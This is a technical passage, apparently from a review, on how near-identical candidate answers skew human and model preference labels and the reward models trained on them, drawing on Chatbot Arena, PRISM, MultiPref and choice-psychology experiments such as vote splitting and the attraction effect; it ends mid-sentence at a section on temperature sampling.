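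Whatever the cause, differences in decisiveness between pairs can make a reward model rank answers wrongly. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose the votes come out as follows:

| Pair | Share choosing the better answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 52.5% | 0.1 |
| A against C | 52.5% | 0.1 |
| B against C | 62.2% | 0.5 |

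The majority is right on every pair. But fitting Bradley–Terry to equal numbers of votes on the three pairs gives scores of about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B's clear win over C raises its score above A's, although most annotators prefer A to both B and C. This could easily happen if B and C were near-copies and A were a different kind of answer. Training would then push the policy towards B. If every pair had the same $k$, the scores would only be scaled by a common factor, and the ranking would stay correct.

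Response times might help distinguish pairs of equally good answers from pairs whose difference annotators missed. Xing analysed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice showed which bar was probably closer but gave almost no information about how much closer. The same difference also moved one person's log-odds six times as much as another's. But reading two paragraphs of advice is a very different task, and annotators' response times may depend mostly on the answers' length.

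### More ties and more one-sided votes

Nearly identical answers can produce more ties and also more one-sided votes among the annotators who choose. Suppose an annotator declares a tie whenever their liking for the two answers differs by less than 0.5, the true gap is 0.3, and $\sigma$ is 1.

| | Noise correlation 0 | Noise correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 44% | 39% |
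| Call a tie | 27% | 48% |
| Choose the worse answer | 29% | 13% |
| Better answer's share of untied votes | 61% | 75% |

When the noise is correlated, the difference in how much a rater likes the two answers varies less, so it falls below the threshold for a tie more often. Raters also rarely like the worse answer much more than the better one, so the better answer gets a larger share of the votes that aren't ties.

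The example also shows that discarding ties can exaggerate decisiveness. Thurstone's formula gives $k = \sqrt{1/0.25} = 2$, but the log-odds among untied votes rise from 0.44 to 1.10, a factor of 2.5. Estimates of $k$ therefore depend on how the analyst handles ties, and two datasets with different tie buttons may not be comparable.

### Experiments on similar options

Psychologists have found that similarity can make a choice easier. Russo and Rosen (1975), in *An eye fixation analysis of multialternative choice*, write that for a fixed difference in value, people choose the better of two options more often when the options are alike. They call this a basic phenomenon of choice between two options and cite demonstrations with colour patches, geometric figures, famous people and gambles. The geometric figures come from a 1969 study by Tversky and Russo. Shape might matter there because comparing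 the sizes of two rectangles is simpler than comparing a rectangle with a triangle.

Their own experiments suggest that people seek out these easier comparisons. The researchers tracked people's eye movements during choices among six used cars, and treated two cars of the same make as similar. In the first experiment, 83% of the similar pairs were among the first that people compared, against 20% of dissimilar pairs with matching values. In the third experiment, where only one in three sets contained a similar pair, the figures were 20% and 12%. Each experiment had just four participants.

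When there is no right answer, as with preferences, researchers can test a consistency rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. Every model that predicts paired choices from one fixed score per option, including Bradley–Terry, implies this rule. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews many studies in which people break it. In 1971 Rumelhart and Greeno showed people pairs of celebrities and asked which one they would rather talk to for an hour. The choices broke the rule in 46% of the possible triplets. Two earlier studies of gambles found rates of 25% and 26%.

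These rates are hard to interpret on their own. Vote shares from a limited number of choices will sometimes break the rule by chance even if the underlying probabilities obey it. A violation also can't be attributed to similarity unless the similar pair is the one with the surprisingly one-sided vote.

One case that Rieskamp and colleagues describe does have this pattern. It involves three gambles with nearly equal expected values:

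- A: a 29% chance of winning $3.
- B: a 5% chance of winning $17.50.
- C: a 9% chance of winning $9.70.

People preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time. From these shares, Bradley–Terry predicts that they will prefer A to C 79% of the time, and even the weaker consistency rule requires at least 72%. The actual share was 51%. The researchers calculated these shares from ratings of how strongly people preferred each gamble. Mellers and Biagini reanalysed the data in 1994 and attributed the low share to the similarity of B and C. Both gambles rarely pay out, so people comparing them concentrate on the prizes, and $17.50 looks much better than $9.70.

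People choose gamble C over A 49% of the time, and B over A 41% of the time. By that measure, C should be slightly better than B, but people clearly prefer B when they compare the two directly. Extra decisiveness cannot explain this reversal, because any positive $k$ changes only the size of a gap. Similarity seems to have changed which features people judged by. The same could happen with language model answers. If two replies to the presenter give identical advice, an annotator may choose on tone alone, even if tone hardly matters to them when the advice differs.

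Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963), in *Probabilities of choices among very similar objects*, often cited alongside these studies, posed a puzzle like Debreu's, with one cup of tea and two cups of coffee in place of the recordings, and tested it with wagers. Bakshi and colleagues list the study among findings on paired choice, but it is mainly about vote splitting because the puzzle depends on the third cup.

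### Votes between related models in Chatbot Arena

The largest body of modern evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or call a tie. The site uses these votes to give each model a Bradley–Terry score. Xing tested whether any set of scores could account for 15,001 untied votes among 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds formed cycles that no scores can represent, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance ($p = 0.008$). The excess was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side ($p = 0.06$). The test shows that one score per model can't fully account for the votes, but it can't identify which pairs of models cause the mismatch.

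Bakshi and colleagues addressed this by classifying how each pair of models was related before looking at the votes. They used 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. For the main analysis they dropped ties and any pair with fewer than 50 remaining votes, which left 1.14 million votes. They then fitted the scores jointly with one value of $k$ for each relationship, fixing $k$ at 1 for unrelated models.

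| Relationship | Example | Model pairs | $k$ (95% interval) | Share of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 44% |
| Sizes of one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 43% |
| Same lab, different generation | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | – |
| Unrelated | Models from different labs | 2,465 | 1 (reference) | 35% |

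Pairs of more closely related models have higher values, as we would expect if their noise were correlated. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 untied contests, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against the same other models. Closely related models also tie more often, and this mostly holds among pairs with similar score gaps.

Bakshi and colleagues ran the check in that example on every pair with at least three shared opponents. They estimated the log-odds between two models indirectly, from how each did against the shared opponents, and compared this with the direct result. No vote counted towards both numbers. If Bradley–Terry were right, the direct log-odds would rise one for one with the indirect log-odds. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, but 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for models from one lab. This supports the main result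 without relying on a model fitted to all the votes at once.

The treatment of ties affects the result for versions most. Keeping all the ties and giving them their own parameter lowered $k$ for versions to 1.21 but hardly changed the values for sizes (1.23) and models from one lab (1.13). Counting a tie as half a win for each model gave 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06 respectively. All six values are above 1, but anyone quoting the 1.37 should say that it excludes ties.

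Timing could also explain the difference. Arena often runs many comparisons between a new model and its predecessor just after launch, when the mix of voters may be unusual. Giving every model a separate score for each week left the values almost unchanged, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a $k$ of 0.99, so a shared launch period alone doesn't make votes more decisive.

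Bakshi and colleagues also analyzed a later release of 135,634 votes on 53 models from 2025, which included the text of the answers. $k$ rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording and by 7% for each standard deviation of similarity in meaning. Once the analysis included wording, the relationship between two models added almost no predictive power. Votes were less decisive when the answers had very different lengths. These results are consistent with people comparing answers on their differences, which are easier to find when the rest of the text matches.

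The pattern was less clear in a set of 106,134 votes from mid-2024 that also included the answers. Formatting was the best single predictor in that set, and whether the models came from the same family still mattered after accounting for wording. Neither result shows that similar wording causes decisive votes, because related models share much else and people may use them for similar prompts.

The 2025 votes also provide a partial replication. With the same minimum of 50 untied votes per pair, the values were 1.23 for versions, 1.21 for sizes and 1.16 for models from one lab. Each interval is wide and reaches or nearly reaches 1, but a joint test on a slightly larger set of pairs rejects Bradley–Terry ($p = 0.004$). The effect may be smaller than the headline figures. Bakshi and colleagues also estimated scores only from votes between unrelated models, then fitted a single $k$ to the votes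 between all kinds of related models. It was 1.11 in the 2025 data (interval 0.89 to 1.28, resampling whole labs) and 1.10 for models that were new in the later part of the 2024 data.

### Sharper judgements or different voters

The Arena results show that Bradley–Terry misestimates the odds between related models. The same pattern can appear if voters have different tastes, so the results don't show that any individual voter judges similar answers more sharply.

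Suppose two warm models compete with a blunt one. Half the voters like warmth, which adds 2 to their score for a warm model, and the other half dislike it, which subtracts 2. Apart from warmth, the first warm model scores 0.5 and the other two models score 0. Each voter's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

When voters compare the two warm models directly, the taste for warmth cancels out, and the first wins 62% of the votes, a log-odds gap of 0.5. Against the blunt model, the first warm model wins 92% of the votes of people who like warmth and 18% of the others' votes, for an average of 55.3%. The second wins 88% and 12%, for an average of 50%. Under Bradley–Terry, these two averages imply a gap of only 0.21 between the warm models. The gap in the direct votes is 2.3 times as large, although no individual voter found the similar pair easier to judge.

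This is another form of correlated noise, since Thurstone's noise can represent differences between people. A standard reward model gives each answer one score for all annotators, so it would have the same problem. But the remedy could differ, because modelling each annotator's taste would help if people disagree about warmth, but not if every annotator compares similar answers more precisely.

The same arithmetic applies if the voters agree but the prompts differ. Two related models may both be good at code and bad at poetry, while an unrelated model has the opposite strengths. Averaging over prompts would then make votes between the two related models look too decisive. This matters for Arena, which gives each model one score across all prompts. A reward model scores each answer given its prompt, so this part of the effect may not apply to it.

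Bakshi and colleagues tried to separate the two by sorting prompts into 20 topics and letting each model's score vary by topic. In the 2025 data, the values of $k$ rose slightly instead of falling, to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. But the topics were broad, and related models tended to do well and badly on the same ones. In a separate test, where language models chose among three answers, the effect was weaker within prompts than across them, which also suggests that prompts contribute to it.

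More direct evidence of correlated noise comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers shown together on a scale from 1 to 100. Bakshi and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating and measured how the remaining variation correlated between models. The correlation was 0.14 for unrelated models, 0.33 for models from the same lab, 0.27 for sizes of the same model and 0.50 for versions of the same model. In Thurstone's formula, these correlations would give $k$ values of 1.13, 1.08 and 1.31 respectively for the three kinds of related models, fairly close to the Arena estimates. However, the figure for versions comes from only two pairs of models, and ratings can correlate because both models failed on a prompt, not only because a person likes their shared style.

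MultiPref avoids another weakness of Arena, which chooses the pairings itself and compares some models much more often than others. MultiPref compared every pairing of six models about 500 times, and two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers. Bakshi and colleagues estimated $k$ at 1.47 for two sizes of one model and 1.11 for models from one lab. With so few models, the intervals are very wide (0.83 to 2.37 for sizes). The estimate for sizes was much higher from crowdworkers' judgments (1.81) than from experts' (1.14). The results are compatible with Arena's, but also with no effect.

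### Two samples from one policy

In RLHF, the most common near-copies are two answers from the same policy to the same prompt. Arena's method can't measure $k$ for these pairs because it gives each model a single score. The score gap between the two answers is therefore zero, and multiplying it by any $k$ predicts an even split. Measuring $k$ requires a separate score for each answer, which is only possible if the answer is also compared with other answers to that prompt.

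Stiennon and colleagues released a suitable dataset in 2020. Trained labellers had chosen one short summary from each pair. Almost all the summaries were of Reddit posts, and many appeared in more than one pair. Some pairs contained two samples from one policy. Others compared different versions or sizes of a model, unrelated kinds of model, or a model and a human writer. Bakshi and colleagues fitted 177,467 of these comparisons, covering 21,462 posts. They gave each summary its own quality and let quality vary more for some policies than for others, because a policy whose samples differ widely in quality could otherwise appear to have a high $k$. They set $k$ to 1 for comparisons between a human summary and a model's.

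For two samples from one policy, $k$ was 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24). Several other results are evidence against interpreting this as a smaller version of the Arena effect, although it looks like one.

Neither the training part nor the validation part of the dataset shows the effect clearly by itself. The estimate is 1.02 (0.94 to 1.08) for the training part and 1.08 (0.93 to 1.18) for the validation part. The combined estimate is 1.17, which is odd because it is higher than both. Fitting the parts together also changes the estimates of summary quality and of variation between labellers, and this may partly explain the higher figure.

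Among pairs of model-written summaries, $k$ fell by about 7% for each standard deviation increase in the similarity between their embeddings, whereas in Arena it rose with similarity. Labellers also reported less confidence in same-policy comparisons than the estimated gaps would predict. Both findings fit Xing's account better than correlated noise, since a labeller who can't find the difference between two summaries will be unsure and choose nearly at random. However, the analysis measured similarity in meaning, not wording, and wording was the better predictor in Arena.

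The method is also imprecise. When Bakshi and colleagues ran it on simulated votes with a known $k$, the errors were up to half the size of the effect they had found in real data. Increasing the number of random draws in the calculation left $k$ at 1.16 for same-policy pairs but raised it from 1.04 to 1.15 for pairs from different model families. With more draws, same-policy pairs are hardly more decisive than pairs from different families. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

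It is therefore unclear whether people judge two samples from one policy more or less decisively than Bradley–Terry predicts. This matters most for datasets that mix same-policy pairs with pairs from different models. Suppose comparisons with other models' answers put two samples 0.20 apart in reward. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training should multiply the odds of the better sample by 7.4, as in the earlier example of warm answers. If same-policy pairs had a $k$ of 1.37 and the reward model learned the gap only from votes comparing the two samples directly, training would multiply the odds by more than 15. With a $k$ below 1, training would favour the better sample too little. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it uses one penalty strength for every pair.

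A new experiment could settle the question by having annotators compare two samples from one policy with each other and with the same set of answers from other models. Pairs with a fairly clear winner would be the most useful. Even if the comparisons with other models' answers gave the score gap exactly, distinguishing a $k$ of 1.37 from a $k$ of 1 would take about 2,900 direct votes on pairs where Bradley–Terry predicts a 55% win rate for the stronger answer, but only about 200 where it predicts 70%.

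## Choosing among three or more answers when some are near-copies

Vote splitting starts when a third answer joins the set. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with guesses at a person's favourite pet. If half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, they split evenly between "dog" and "cat". When "feline" is added, dog lovers still choose "dog", but cat lovers pick "cat" or "feline" at random because they have no reason to favour either word. "Dog" then gets 1/2 of the choices, and "cat" and "feline" get 1/4 each.

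Softmax can match those shares only by scoring "dog" above "cat" by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A reward model fitted to the labels would then predict that people prefer "dog" to "cat" two to one, although they are evenly divided between the two. The annotators made no mistakes, and collecting more labels would only make the estimate of this wrong score more precise.

The example assumes that people care only about the kind of answer. Real annotators often like one near-copy slightly better than another, so their votes may split less evenly between the two.

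### When the more popular kind of answer loses

If one kind of answer is only moderately more popular, vote splitting can reverse the ranking. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a warm reply to the panicking presenter and 40% prefer a blunt one. They see two warm near-copies, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a blunt answer, $y_3$. Each warm answer gets 0.3 of the votes and the blunt one gets 0.4. The fitted scores then satisfy

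$$r(y_3) - r(y_1) = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} = \ln\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.29,$$

so the blunt answer scores highest. If the same people had seen only $y_2$ and $y_3$, the warm answer would have led by $\ln(3/2)$, or 0.41.

In practice the mixture varies from set to set, because developers draw the answers at random. Xu and colleagues worked out when the popular kind loses overall. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer warm answers, $z$ the share of the policy's samples that are warm, and $K$ the number of answers in a set (no relation to decisiveness, $k$). Assume again that people care only about the kind of answer, and that the reward model gives all answers of one kind the same score. With enough labels and sets of three or more, warm answers end up with the lower score if

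$$p < F(z) = \frac{z - z^K}{1 - z^K - (1-z)^K}.$$

Sets that are all warm or all blunt contain no information about which kind people prefer, so only mixed sets matter. If both kinds had the same score, softmax would predict that warm answers win a mixed set in proportion to their number, such as three times in four when three of four answers are warm. $F(z)$ is the average of that proportion over all mixed sets. (The average over all sets is $z$. Leaving out the all-warm sets subtracts $z^K$, and the denominator is the probability of a mixed set.) But annotators choose a warm answer with probability $p$ in every mixed set, no matter how many warm answers it contains. If $p$ is below $F(z)$, warm answers win less often than softmax predicts for equal scores, and the fitting procedure lowers their score.

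For pairs, $F(z)$ is always 1/2, because every mixed pair has one answer of each kind. For sets of three it is $(1+z)/3$, and as $K$ grows it approaches $z$. The table gives the share of people who must prefer warm answers for those answers to score higher.

| Share of samples that are warm | Pairs | Sets of 3 | Sets of 4 | Sets of 8 | Very large sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 34% | 24% | 20% |
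| 60% | 50% | 53% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 66% | 76% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 63% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

When 80% of sampled answers are warm and 60% of people prefer warm answers, warm answers tie with the others in sets of three and lose in sets of four. Rare kinds of answer benefit. If only 20% of samples are warm, warm answers win in sets of four even when just 35% of people prefer them.

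The threshold cannot exceed $(K-1)/K$, because the most lopsided mixed set has $K-1$ answers of one kind. Sets of four therefore cannot reverse a preference that three-quarters of people hold, but they still shrink the score gap. If 80% of people prefer warm answers and 80% of samples are warm, the gap is 0.78 with sets of four, compared with 1.39 with pairs.

Xu and colleagues ran simulations with 60% support for the popular kind and a policy that produced it 80% of the time. Given enough labels, policies trained on pairs consistently produced the popular kind, while those trained on larger sets of answers consistently produced the other kind. They proved that with these larger sets, the popular kind's probability falls to zero as the number of labels grows. This extreme result depends on their training objective, in which the reward term grows with the number of labels while the penalty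 for moving away from the starting model stays fixed.

The damage is still large with an ordinary penalty strength of 0.1. Training on labels for sets of four reduces the policy's share of warm answers from 80% to 17%. If the same people had labelled pairs, training would have raised that share to 99.6%.

Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula and fails under the same condition. It writes each answer's score in terms of the policy's probabilities. Every set of scores corresponds to some policy, so the best-fitting policy is the same one that reward modelling would reach in two steps.

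Because $F(z)$ lies between 1/2 and $z$, a majority's favourite can lose only if the policy already produces it more often than people prefer it. Post-training often causes this. In the earlier example based on Dierking and colleagues' formula, a 55% preference for warm answers led to a policy that was warm 92% of the time. If a developer drew sets of four answers from that policy for a second round of labels, warm answers would need 72% support to keep the higher score.

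The next round could reverse the error. Once training has cut warm answers to 17% of samples, the blunt near-copies split the votes, and warm answers need only 32% support. If a developer trained each round only on new labels, the policy could swing back and forth.

### Picking the best of four

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early use of this format. The researchers sampled four texts from one version of GPT-2, asked annotators to pick the best, and fitted the softmax formula to the choices. Annotators have to read the prompt only once to judge all four texts. The researchers also sampled at a temperature below 1 to improve quality, which tends to make the four texts more alike.

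Asking people to choose among several answers can work. Models trained with 5,000 such labels to continue a story in a given style produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. In that task, the annotators were told to look for one quality, such as positive sentiment, so most of them probably favoured the same kind of text. Vote splitting between near-copies does more harm when annotators' opinions are more divided.

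Annotators often disagreed about which of the four texts was best. On sentiment and on summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired annotators 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Ziegler and colleagues point out that the task has no clear right answer, especially when outputs are similar. Annotators can disagree often even if they have the same taste. If they all prefer one kind of answer and the set contains two equally good near-copies of it, two annotators will pick the same copy only half the time.

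Ziegler and colleagues also tracked progress by showing annotators two samples from the original model and two from the model in training. An even mixture like this protects against vote splitting reversing the preference between the models, because each model's votes are split between two samples. The researchers could also add these labels to the reward model's training data.

People also choose among three or more answers outside formal labelling. Xu and colleagues mention tools that suggest several replies to a worker helping a customer. The worker's choice then becomes training data, and the suggestions usually come from one model.

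Xu and colleagues tested the reversal on a real reward model, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using a single prompt that asked whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. They also used GPT-4 as the annotators. In 70% of cases they told it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more, and in the other 30% as someone who wanted a concise answer.

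One training set had 800 pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The other had 800 sets of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both. Under Luce's axiom, tripling the number of GPT-4 answers should have raised that share to about 88%.

The researchers then tested each reward model on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted the annotators' choice about 70% of the time, which is roughly the best possible when 30% of annotators disagree with the majority. The model trained on sets of four was right less than 50% of the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. This is expected, because three GPT-4 answers that split 70% of the votes get about 23% each, less than the single GPT-3.5 answer's 30%. With a fixed mixture of three GPT-4 answers to one GPT-3.5 answer,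 GPT-4 would have needed more than 75% of the votes to score higher.

Xu and colleagues report similar results with other prompts. But the instructions divided the simulated annotators into two groups with opposite tastes, and members of each group had little reason to prefer one of several similar answers over another. The experiment therefore shows what a reward model learns when votes split, but it doesn't measure how often people's votes split.

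### Near-copies in a pool of pairs

Annotators who see only two answers at a time can't split their votes among several. Near-copies can still distort the scores if the same answers appear in many pairs.

In voting theory, candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them, according to *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). A voting rule satisfies independence of clones, a property Tideman introduced in 1987, if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from that group of clones. A simple vote does not satisfy it. In an example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), an Indian restaurant wins with 48% of the votes because two Chinese restaurants split the rest.

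*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* adds that the Borda count, which some standard RLHF methods use implicitly, also fails badly. The Borda count ranks answers by the total number of comparisons they win. Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking as the Borda count when every pair of answers gets the same number of votes.

Suppose 55% of people prefer a warm answer to a blunt one. A second blunt answer, nearly identical to the first, does equally well against the warm answer but loses to the first blunt answer 90% of the time. If answers are scored by their average win rate, the warm answer scores 55%. The first blunt answer wins 45% of the time against the warm answer and 90% against its near-copy, so it scores 67.5% and ranks first. Without the near-copy, the warm answer would have ranked first. As in Xing's three-answer example, comparisons between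 near-copies have changed how one of them ranks against a different answer.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in simulated training. With two options, B and R, RLHF gave almost all the probability to B, the majority's choice. When the dataset also included a third option, G, RLHF gave almost all the probability to R.

Xu and colleagues found another problem in methods that use the policy's own probabilities as scores. One of these methods, inclusive learning, is meant to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. Suppose 60% of people prefer warm answers, and there are ten ways to write a warm answer and a hundred ways to write a blunt one. To match people's votes between warm and blunt answers, the policy must make each warm version 1.5 times as likely as each blunt version. It then gives a warm answer only $15/(15+100)$, or 13%,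 of the time.

Xu and colleagues suggest this would favour long answers, because there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), another training method, has the same weakness. Ordinary reward modelling avoids it when comparing pairs of answers, because the number of alternative wordings doesn't affect the score.

### How much votes split in practice

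Bakshi and colleagues used language models as judges to test whether a near-copy takes votes mainly from its twin. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 English prompts from Chatbot Arena. The test compared two kinds of three-answer set. The first contained answers from two related models, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and an unrelated model, $T$. The second replaced $S_2$'s answer with one from another unrelated model, $U$. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing $T$'s answer over $S_1$'s should be the same in both.

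Complete vote splitting is a useful benchmark. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are equally good and take votes only from each other, adding $S_2$ halves the votes for $S_1$ and leaves those for $T$ unchanged. This doubles the odds of $T$ over $S_1$, which raises the log-odds by 0.69.

DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4.1 nano acted as judges and made 138,400 judgments in total, including comparisons of two answers. Bakshi and colleagues rotated the order of the answers and chose $U$ to be about as strong as $S_2$. Both precautions were necessary because a judge that sometimes picks the first answer regardless of its content can shift the odds when $U$ and $S_2$ differ in strength.

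Pooled over prompts, the average shift was +0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), about a seventh of the shift that complete splitting would produce. Individual judges averaged from +0.07 to +0.14. Within prompts, the average shift was only +0.03 (−0.03 to +0.09). In that analysis, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 each showed a clear shift of +0.12, but the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 were slightly negative.

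The pooled figure is larger at least partly because related models do well on the same prompts. This can shift the odds even without vote splitting. Suppose $S_1$ and $S_2$ are each four times as strong as $T$ on half the prompts and a quarter as strong on the rest, while $U$ always equals $T$. If Luce's axiom holds on every prompt, the pooled odds of $T$ over $S_1$ are 1.27 when $S_2$ is the third option and 0.79 when $U$ is, a shift of 0.48.

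A reward model scores an answer given its prompt, so the within-prompt figure is more relevant. But it may be too low for human annotators. Each judge had a single instruction, to pick the most helpful, correct and well-written answer, so its repeated choices resemble those of one person. Xu and colleagues' simulated annotators split their votes much more because their instructions gave them two opposing tastes, and a pool of human annotators will also vary in taste.

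Bakshi and colleagues looked for this effect in PRISM's human ratings, treating the top-rated answer in each of 7,990 opening turns as the person's choice. They compared sets with answers from two related models to sets with an answer from only one of them. The shift in favour of the unrelated answer was +0.17 (−0.06 to +0.39) for versions of one model, −0.03 for different sizes of one model and +0.04 for other models from one lab, and all three intervals include zero.

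The shift was clear for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, at +0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). These two were unusually similar and gave identical answers in 25 sets. Excluding sets in which people gave two answers the same top rating raised the estimate to +0.50 for the Claude pair and to +0.22 for versions in general. The overall figure for versions is close to the +0.20 that Bakshi and colleagues calculated from how the ratings varied together, as expected if correlated noise causes the splitting.

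Sets with three near-copies and one other answer illustrate what these shifts would mean for a reward model. A nested logit, which groups similar options, makes the loss per copy proportional to the logarithm of the number of copies, so the figure for two copies can be roughly converted to one for three.

| Evidence | Shift in log-odds with two copies | Share of complete splitting | Support the three copies need to outscore the other answer |
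|---|---|---|---|
| Complete splitting | 0.69 | 100% | 75% |
| People, Claude 2.0 and 2.1 | 0.40 | 58% | 65% |
| Model judges, pooled over prompts | 0.10 | 14% | 54% |
| Model judges, within prompts | 0.03 | 4% | 51% |

Vote splitting would reverse only close contests if annotators behaved like the model judges, but it could reverse a preference held by almost two-thirds of annotators if they treated near-copies as people treated Claude 2.0 and 2.1. These experiments didn't include sets with two samples from one policy, which may be even more alike than those two models' answers.

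### Elimination by aspects

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a theory that explains why a near-copy of an option takes votes from the original. The theory treats each option as a set of features, or aspects. A person picks one aspect at random, with probability proportional to its importance, and rules out every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option is left. The reference article *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who first rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the choice by distance from the beach and by guest reviews.

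An aspect that all the remaining options share can't rule any of them out, so it has no effect. With two options, the theory reduces to a formula by Frank Restle, which the lecture notes *Heuristic Choice Models* present as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{v(A\setminus B)}{v(A\setminus B) + v(B\setminus A)},$$

where $v(A\setminus B)$ is the total weight of the aspects that $A$ has and $B$ lacks.

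Suppose two warm replies share the aspect of sympathy, with weight 1. The first also has a good detail of its own, with weight 0.2, and the second has a lesser one, with weight 0.1. A third, blunt reply has only briskness, with weight 1.

| Answers shown | First warm answer | Second warm answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warm, blunt | 54.5% | – | 45.5% |
| Second warm, blunt | – | 52.4% | 47.6% |
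| Both warm | 66.7% | 33.3% | – |
| All three | 37.7% | 18.8% | 43.5% |

Adding a second, nearly identical warm answer lowers the first warm answer's share by 17 percentage points and the blunt answer's by 2. The blunt answer then comes first, although it loses to either warm answer in a two-way comparison.

The same theory predicts the extra decisiveness that Bakshi and colleagues found in Arena votes. Based on how often each warm answer beats the blunt one, Bradley–Terry would predict that the first warm answer beats the second 52% of the time. The actual figure is 67%, because sympathy doesn't affect the choice when both answers have it.

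Elimination by aspects also predicts that an answer with no advantage over its near-copy gets no votes. If the second warm answer lost its one good detail, the first would have everything the second has and more. People would never choose the second, and the other two answers would get the same shares as if it weren't there.

### When a worse copy helps its twin

Experiments have contradicted that last prediction. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982), 153 business students chose among products described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40. The decoy was clearly worse than the first beer but not the second, which cost more.

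Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding one raised the share choosing the option it resembled by an average of 9.2 percentage points. For one car, the share rose from 44% to 66%. This is now called the attraction effect. It was smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. They chose the similar option 56% of the time with the decoy and 53% without it, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers.

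Starting from an even split, a gain of 9.2 points raises the log-odds of the better twin against the unrelated option by 0.37. This is more than half the size of the effect of complete vote splitting between two copies, and in the opposite direction. Random utility models can't reproduce this rise or the one in the earlier experiment with pens.

Huber and colleagues discuss several explanations. A decoy with a quality rating of 40 widens the range of quality, which could make the gap between 50 and 70 seem less important. But an even worse decoy, rated 30, had no larger effect, so range alone does not explain the effect. People may instead compare options two at a time and favor the one that wins an easy comparison.

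The attraction effect is less reliable when options aren't described with numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that it may be restricted to products whose features are all given as numbers. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports that only 11 of 91 attempts to produce it gave reliable effects, and that verbal descriptions and pictures made it much smaller. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) notes that it has very rarely appeared with images of objects or the objects themselves.

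Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found both the attraction effect and the similarity effect in a single perceptual task, so neither effect requires options described by numbers. In the similarity effect, a new option takes choices mainly from the existing option it most resembles.

Language model answers resemble verbal descriptions more than tables of prices and ratings, so the attraction effect is probably small in preference labels. Claude Haiku 5.5's choices in the judge experiment are weak evidence of the effect. When the set included answers from two sizes of one model, the larger model's answer gained votes from the unrelated answer instead of losing votes to the smaller model's answer. The other three judges did not show this pattern.

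Which effect dominates depends mainly on how many votes the extra copy wins for itself. Huber and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the attraction effect because their added options were good enough to take a substantial share of the votes. Two samples from one policy are often about equally good, so vote splitting is more likely. In the elimination example, the second warm answer takes 17 points from the first, and a typical attraction effect of 9 points would offset only about half of this loss.

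Attraction is more likely when one copy is obviously worse, for instance because it breaks off mid-sentence. Few people would choose it, but it might make the complete version look better than it would beside the blunt answer alone. If the difference is easy to miss, such as a wrong dosage deep in a long reply, annotators may treat the copies as equally good. They then split their votes between the correct copy and the wrong one, and a different kind of answer can finish ahead of both.

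## Getting different answers from one model

A developer can reduce the number of near-copies before any annotator sees them. The easiest methods change how the policy picks each token. Others generate more answers than needed and discard most of them, or ask the model to write several different answers together.

### Temperature and top-p

Temperature sampling raises every token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales:

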